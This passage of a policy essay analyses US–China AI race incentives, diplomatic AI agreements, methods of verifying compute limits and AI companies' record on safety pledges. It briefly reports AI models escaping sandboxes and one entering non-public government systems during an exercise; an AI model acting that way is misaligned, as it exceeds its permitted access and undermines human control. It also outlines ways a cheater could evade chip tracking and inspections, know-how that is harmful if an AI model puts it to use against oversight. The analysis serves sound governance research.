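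Penalties deter cheating in the low-risk case. A state gains 20 more by racing against a restrained rival than by holding back, so an expected penalty above 20 removes the incentive to cheat. If a cheating state has only a 50% chance of being caught, the actual penalty has to exceed 40.

States can also punish cheating by ending their own restraint. This threat works if they expect to face the same choice many times, but it works badly if one round might decide the outcome, because the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. That is one reason to divide an agreement into small steps, such as a short wait before each new generation of models, so that neither side can win the race by cheating once.

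### Why more racers and more information can make things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up in such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

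A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so it gains εse/µ.
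- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. This happens at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

More teams raise the danger because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded race. Cutting safety still improves its chances of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose total safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

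Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its payoff would be about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, its payoff would be s(1 − e). To deter the runner-up from trying, the leader must keep s at or below Δ/e. If e = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster to stay ahead.

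The following risks of disaster come from the paper's formulas, with µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case where there is any risk. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities generally raises the risk, but it can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot. Adding teams also generally raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if precautions barely slow teams down and each team knows only its own capability.

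More than two companies build frontier models, so a deal that made the US and Chinese governments each responsible for all their own developers would bring the race closer to the one in the two-team columns. Armstrong and colleagues also consider merging groups the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

The result about information doesn't carry over directly to inspections under an agreement, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. Each chooses its safety level alone, so it can use what it learns about rivals only to compete. States with an agreement could also use information to check that the other side was keeping it. The paper acknowledges that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and that coordination might let teams escape the equilibrium. The model does show that sharing facts about capability is risky before any agreement exists. OpenAI and Anthropic did something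 close to this when they published their loss curves. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a developer is under an agreed limit, not how far under.

The model also assumes a single prize with only one winner. The danger would be smaller if a country could survive coming second, as advocates of resilience hope.

### What the two governments say about the risk

In public, the US and Chinese governments have both talked as if the risk were too low to justify slowing down. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the US needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that people in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Sedensky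 (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump has said slowing down would help China catch up.

Each side suspects that restraint would mainly benefit the other. In the invented game, low estimates of risk and low trust both lead to a race, so better evidence of danger might not be enough to prevent one.

But public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because a government that hopes for concessions has a reason to sound unworried. When the two presidents met in Washington ten days later, Xi spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that American diplomats were by then proposing a formal channel to China, despite Trump's posts.

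### What the United States and China have agreed

States can agree to meet and exchange views on AI, to share information they might prefer to hide, or to accept limits on what they do. Only limits restrain them directly, though talks and shared information can make limits easier to negotiate.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI between their governments, the first such talks under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two countries had held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as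 a first AI dialogue within the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

At their summit that week, the leaders committed to a continuing AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and called the technology super intelligence, while the Chinese text gave the date as "in November" and used the term artificial intelligence. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

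The larger problem is that the governments have not said what the channel is for. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted at the time that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't settle who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

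Chinese officials seem to have seen the gaps too. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the specifics would have to wait for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the two sides should settle how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item is the most ambitious because it would attach a consequence to breaking the agreement.

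It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but it doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

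So far, the dialogue has consisted only of talks. The channel is a promise to share information about incidents, but nobody has defined what counts as an incident. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development.

The two countries have come closest to agreeing on a limit for AI in weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement would go further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

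Even so, this is a weak limit. "Major" and "involved" are very vague, Xinhua didn't mention the limit in its account of the meeting, and neither side could easily tell whether the other had complied. The limit also covers only who controls a weapon, so a country could comply fully and still build a frontier model that nobody could shut down.

The two governments distrust each other most obviously over chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls restrain only the rival, so they aren't evidence of American restraint. They might be useful in a bargain, because looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September,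 and Washington could offer them in return for a limit that both sides could check. But the US kept export controls out of the September talks on incident alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Whether a state would use the channel

A state is most likely to report an incident when staying silent would hurt it more than reporting would. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington would not need the threat of a penalty to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident, because Beijing might otherwise retaliate. Beijing would have the same reason to warn Washington if a Chinese model entered an American system.

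If a model escaped but never left a Chinese laboratory's own network, Beijing would gain little by reporting it and would reveal an embarrassing failure and something about its models' abilities. Washington would face the same incentives after an escape inside an American laboratory. Yet these internal escapes may be the most useful incidents to share, because they are early evidence of whether developers can still control their models. If such reports raised both governments' estimates of the risk, they could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

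Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. This would be easier to agree on, but it would probably leave out most internal failures. Cooperation could also start below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first. California already requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, so it has information to share, but it can't commit the federal government to anything.

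### Summits, the UN and China's own organisation

Multilateral diplomacy on AI has produced many more texts. Most of those in the table are at the level of talk.

| Forum | What governments agreed | Positions of the US and China | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so they should cooperate | Both signed | Talk |
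| Seoul summit, May 2024 | To work out shared thresholds for severe risks | The US signed the ministers' statement; China did not | Talk about future limits |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | General principles for open, inclusive and safe AI | China signed; the US did not | Talk |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on secure and widely available AI | Both signed | Talk |
| UN scientific panel, created August 2025 | 40 experts summarise the evidence without prescribing policy | China supports it; the US voted against its membership | Shared information |
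| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created August 2025 | Regular meetings of all member states | China supports it; the US opposes central governance of AI | Talk |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Cooperation on developing and sharing AI | China leads it; the US is outside | Talk and shared technology |
| UN arms conference in Geneva, November 2026 | To begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons | The US wanted a slower, non-binding process | Negotiation of a limit |

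The summits are the best available test of whether governments follow through on AI, because they were held repeatedly, and the results are not encouraging. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would develop thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. No government faced consequences, because the promise was voluntary. The signatories also changed from one summit to the next. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, and the US and Britain did not sign the Paris one. Getting both the US and China to sign in Delhi required a statement that committed them to very little.

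A similar trade-off applies to the September call for control and Britain's planned Manchester Compact. The US or China will probably reject a demanding text, and one that both accept may not restrain either country.

The US objects to global regulation in principle. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen. This rules out a world regulator for now, but not an agreement between two governments, such as the incident channel. Supporters of shared rules might therefore get further by starting with the two leading powers and inviting others to join, as MIRI's draft does, than by seeking every country's consent.

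China's public position sounds more favourable. In July 2026 Xi called for common governance rules and technical standards, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mostly from the Global South, which would make 29 with China. The organisation appeals to poorer countries because it offers them access to AI that a few American companies might otherwise control. That access may be valuable, but members who want it have good reason to resist a treaty that restricts training or open models. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

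China has given up little so far by supporting global rules. It can praise them knowing that the US will refuse, just as Anthropic could offer to pause under conditions that were far from being met. Nobody will know how sincere China's offer is unless an American government accepts it.

The heads of two AI companies have asked for more than governments have offered. At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with limits every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. States would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to sign because most states have already renounced such weapons. For the same reason, signing it would be weak evidence that states would give up something they want. The main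 benefit of the ban would be to give states practice in checking each other's compliance.

The UN decision on autonomous weapons shows how long states can take to move from discussing limits to setting them. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

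Frontier AI is a harder subject in some ways, because states must limit what they build as well as how they use it. It also changes faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years the experts have for their draft. A treaty negotiated over that period would need limits that officials could update without renegotiating the whole text.

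### What would count as restraint

A government that intends to race can still sign a declaration, attend a dialogue and praise human control, so an action is good evidence of restraint only if a state that intended to race would be unwilling to take it.

The invented game gives a rough idea of how large a sacrifice such an action has to involve. A state that believes the low figures and plans to race gets 15 if its rival races and 80 if it tricks the rival into holding back, so it would fake any gesture that meant giving up less than 65. A state that believes the high figures gets −20 from a race and 60 from shared restraint, so it would give up as much as 80 to secure restraint. Only the sincere state would make a gesture that meant giving up between 65 and 80.

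A state can credibly show that it means to hold back without making a large sacrifice, if the same gesture would hurt a state that is racing more. Stopping work on advanced AI meets this condition, because a state that plans to win would lose time it badly wants, while one that already plans to slow down would lose little.

By this standard, the clearest evidence would be the US and Chinese governments publishing a common threshold and each ordering a leading developer to hold back a training run above it. The developer would have to be ready to start, since postponing a run it could not yet afford would prove nothing. Each government would also have to let the other confirm that the chips were idle or doing permitted work. A company's own pause, such as OpenAI's in September, doesn't meet the standard because the company can end it at any time and its government has promised nothing.

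Smaller steps would show less. If the two governments published a definition of a serious incident when Trump and Xi next meet, in Miami in mid-December, the channel for reporting such incidents could start to work. If either government then used it to report an internal escape that the other would never have discovered, that would be a good sign of honesty, though not yet of restraint.

Holding back one training run would not show that the arrangement would last. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the leaders of China and the US extended their trade truce by only two months, which is a reason for caution. A harder test would come when one side had a model it believed would put it decisively ahead and had to decide whether to wait.

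## Whether compliance can be checked

If the American and Chinese governments each ordered a developer to hold back a training run, inspectors could already confirm that a known data centre had switched off its chips. They would find it much harder to confirm what a running data centre was computing, or that a government determined to cheat had no secret data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, divides the problem in a similar way. When a developer declares how it has used its chips, inspectors have to check that it produced each model with the stated code, data and compute, and that the model meets the rules, for example by passing a required test. They also have to check for undeclared uses, which could take place in a known data centre with unexplained spare time, in a hidden data centre, or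 on many chips scattered across small sites.

An agreement needs inspectors to check developers' records and also to look for undeclared training. Otherwise, a developer could submit honest records for a safe model while training a forbidden one in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three bottlenecks: ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and halt production if tracking failed.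 Secret factories are unlikely in the next few years because chip plants are so large and complex.

In their survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Several small sites can train one model together, so finding the large buildings would not be enough. With a complete register of chips, a missing chip would be a warning.

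The register would be hardest to complete for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If 100,000 of those were hidden and as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

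### How small a hidden cluster can be

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so a run of C operations takes N chips about C / (N × 10¹⁵) seconds. The table gives the power each cluster would draw, at about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100 chips | Power | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 1 week | 2 years | 198 years |
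| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for MIRI's draft ban, in just over a day. A run of 10²⁶ would take it four months. Sixteen chips draw less power than one fast charger for electric cars, which is far below the size satellites reliably detect.

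Anthropic said in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. That is clearly true of a run of 10²⁴ operations, but much less true of the largest runs, which need so many chips, so much electricity and so many builders that intelligence agencies would have several ways to find them.

A stricter limit is harder to check. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and far above MIRI's. Even if every method they describe worked, a government could not assume the methods would find the much smaller clusters that MIRI wants to monitor.

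### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check compliance. They call them "layers" because each could catch a violation the others missed.

| Layer | How it works | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and log their work | Which programs, models and data a chip used | Basic versions are common; versions secure enough for a treaty need research | The maker or owner may have tampered with the chip |
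| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match the operator's declaration | Needed new designs and analysis methods in 2025 | Hard to install and secure; the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals | More computing than the operator declared | Power meters are ordinary; the analysis was unsolved in 2025 | An operator may disguise forbidden work as permitted work |
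| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards | Anything staff know about, including hidden sites | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Contradictions and unexplained work | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Hidden sites and plans to cheat | Already in use for other purposes | Outsiders can't easily check the evidence |

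Security features in chips could provide the most precise checks. Each chip would use a secret key to sign a record of its work, so that inspectors could detect any later change to the record. This method depends heavily on governments trusting the chip. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a Chinese regulator's claim that Nvidia's H20 chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Whoever is right, a government that suspects a chip is being used to spy on it won't accept the chip's records as proof that its rival is complying. The United States would have the same problem with chips designed in China.

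Network taps avoid part of this problem, because engineers from both countries can examine a separate device before anyone installs it. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and a tap could detect this traffic in a data centre that had declared it was only running finished models. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and takes snapshots of its memory. Its enclosure destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

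Analog sensors would help inspectors with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, comparing the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can explain. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors could account for 95% of the chips' time, the other 5% would be enough for 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost four training runs at the level where MIRI's ban begins. They would have to account for nearly 99% to rule out even one such run. Unexplained time also adds up across quarters, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later.

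Inspectors could test the explanations by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared work. If a developer had falsified 5% of the parts, repeating 60 parts chosen at random would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of exposing the fraud. But a developer could design code and data to pass such spot checks. Both sides would also need a computer they trusted to repeat the work without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

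The layers that rely on people need no new technology. If 100 people know about a secret project and each has a 2% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 87%. With only ten people, it falls to 18%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because a developer will need fewer human accomplices. Fear also makes people less likely to report, particularly in a country that treats disclosure to foreigners as treason.

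Baker and colleagues conclude that the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that the technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and similarly finds that the ones most needed for a treaty, including meters built into chips and ways to prove how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

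Better access for inspectors can partly make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. If the inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist on having them switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Governments could therefore enforce a temporary halt at known sites sooner than a rule that let some kinds of training continue. However, a halt would cost the owners far more.

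### Chip tracking in 2026

Companies and legislators have made the most visible progress on checking where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and so can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

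The proof of identity is easier to attack than the physical limits the check also relies on. If a smuggler extracted the chip's secret key, a cheap device in Malaysia could use it to respond in place of the chip in China.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers 100,000 chips, equal to about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

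The proposed US Chip Security Act would go further by requiring exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether smugglers have diverted them. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, but there is other evidence that chips can be tracked. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

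The annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. The requirements have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

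The details could still make the tracking weak. The version that a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, periodic audits and other methods, and gave the department up to a year to impose them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that audits have to be unannounced, as many nuclear inspections are, or smugglers will move the evidence before inspectors arrive. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that an earlier draft didn't specify what would happen if someone broke into the chip's secure hardware or faked its signals.

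The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Georgetown University's CSET. They favour one central system of location signals, run by a certified third party, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They expect it to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at a manageable price, but think supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

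Even a perfect location system would provide only part of the information needed to check compliance with a treaty. Voltgrid News, citing CSET, reports that location can be determined to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a secret one in the same city. Location also doesn't show what a chip is computing. And because the American rules are meant to keep chips away from China, China has little reason to help make them work. It might join a shared register in return for the looser chip controls that Xi requested in September.

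### Scattered training, better algorithms and secret models

A developer could try to avoid inspection by spreading a training run over many sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain about 1,000 chips and could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days if they worked as efficiently as one site. In practice they would be slower because they would have to exchange large updates over ordinary connections.

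Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this weakness by limiting how much data can enter and leave each group of chips. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each update uses two bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes in total. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, one exchange would take about 44 hours, and training needs many exchanges. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of output a second, so the chips could keep answering users but could hardly take part in a scattered training run. A cheat might compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

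Better algorithms also make hidden clusters more dangerous. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, a training run that takes 10,000 chips four months today could be done in the same time with only 46 chips three years from now, far too few for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Monitoring known sites and new chips would work for longer, which is a good reason to start registering chips while dangerous training runs still need a lot of them.

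Inspectors also have to examine models without stealing them. A developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. Scher and Thiergart describe running the test inside a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and that even a perfectly secure test could be a poor test of the model.

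Finished models need monitoring as well, because they can help to design their successors. Monitoring them requires knowing where every copy is running. The most promising approach in the MIRI survey is to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre, but this can't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

### How inspectors could abuse their access

An inspector who can see a developer's code, data and chips is well placed to steal them. A network tap, for example, could copy a model's weights. Even a list of sites compiled to check compliance, with their power supplies and layouts, would help a government planning to sabotage a rival's projects.

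Tools that can stop a chip are riskier than tools that only observe it. A government or hacker that gained control of a remote shutdown system could disable hospitals and banks that depend on the same chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with tools that both check and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring joint approval would make abuse harder, but it could also let a cheating state's allies delay the response.

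Inspections could also concentrate power within a country. Officials might use interviews to identify disloyal employees, or demand information about research unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to cover a narrow set of violations and to stay out of public view. They warn that better lie detection, which would make interviews more effective, would be easy to abuse. They would also exempt small computing projects from inspection. This would protect universities and start-ups from intrusion, but inspectors would have to examine those projects to enforce a strict compute limit.

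### A demonstration that rivals could rely on

The American and Chinese governments could find out how well verification works by letting experts try to defeat it. Each would open a data centre of about 10,000 chips to the other's inspectors. On dates known only to a neutral referee, a team working for the host would run a forbidden training job, swap the model under evaluation or falsify the records. If the inspectors caught 29 attempts out of 29, both sides could be 95% confident that inspectors would catch at least nine in ten attempts of the same kind, because inspectors who caught only nine in ten would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching all 29.

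The inspectors would have to catch each attempt before the run finished. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 28 hours, so monthly visits would be too infrequent. The referee would also have to count false alarms, because inspectors who monitored 1,000 sites and wrongly accused 1% of them each month would cause ten international disputes a month. Another team should try to steal a planted file through the inspectors' equipment, since no developer would allow devices on site that leaked its models.

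Companies could test the compliance checks first, perhaps with the embedded evaluators that some already host. A test between friendly companies would show that the equipment works, but it would be weak evidence that the checks could catch cheating by a government with spies, its own chip designers and power over its citizens.

Testing whether governments can find hidden data centres would need a separate trial. Each government could install clusters of 16, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in ordinary buildings and challenge the other to find them. If both governments reliably found every cluster of at least 1,000 chips, a slightly smaller cluster could still escape detection. In a year, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The two governments could then be reasonably confident that a limit of 10²⁶ operations was being followed, unless several hidden clusters worked together, but they could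 not yet have any confidence in a limit of 10²⁴.

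## How AI companies have behaved under promises and laws

Governments don't yet inspect each other's chips, but they have several years of evidence about how AI companies treat promises, their own policies and the first AI laws. The promises have mostly produced documents. Companies have also paused work at real cost, but only after accidents, and they decided how long the pauses lasted. The fastest halt of a released model came from a government order that gave no detailed reasons.

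### Promises to governments

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a rubric, using public evidence of what each had done. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was just over 50%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

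A score like this depends on what a company publishes, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score badly. The commitments were often so vague that nobody could say which steps would satisfy them, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. The scores also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because the largest developers might have tested their models without them.

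The pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 was easier to check because it included publishing a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and a few joined later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least four had not. OpenAI reported its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company would keep its other Seoul promise, to hold back a model that exceeded the company's own risk thresholds.

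### Weaker promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which assesses nine leading developers twice a year. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported this finding from the latest edition as of July 2026. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's published framework.

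The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the company much discretion. It sets two main thresholds for a model's capability in dangerous fields. At "High", OpenAI won't deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends what counts as sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

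The Decoder reported that the 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when the first is already available. But if every company had such a clause, a release by the least careful one could allow all the others to loosen their promises.

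On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) had described OpenAI's policy at this level as a pledge to pause development until it could build better controls. The framework itself tells the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued the Astra training and evaluations that met its strictest security requirements, and kept a significant number of others paused until they did. It is unclear whether this broke the promise, because OpenAI had found only that Astra might be at the threshold, and the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards.

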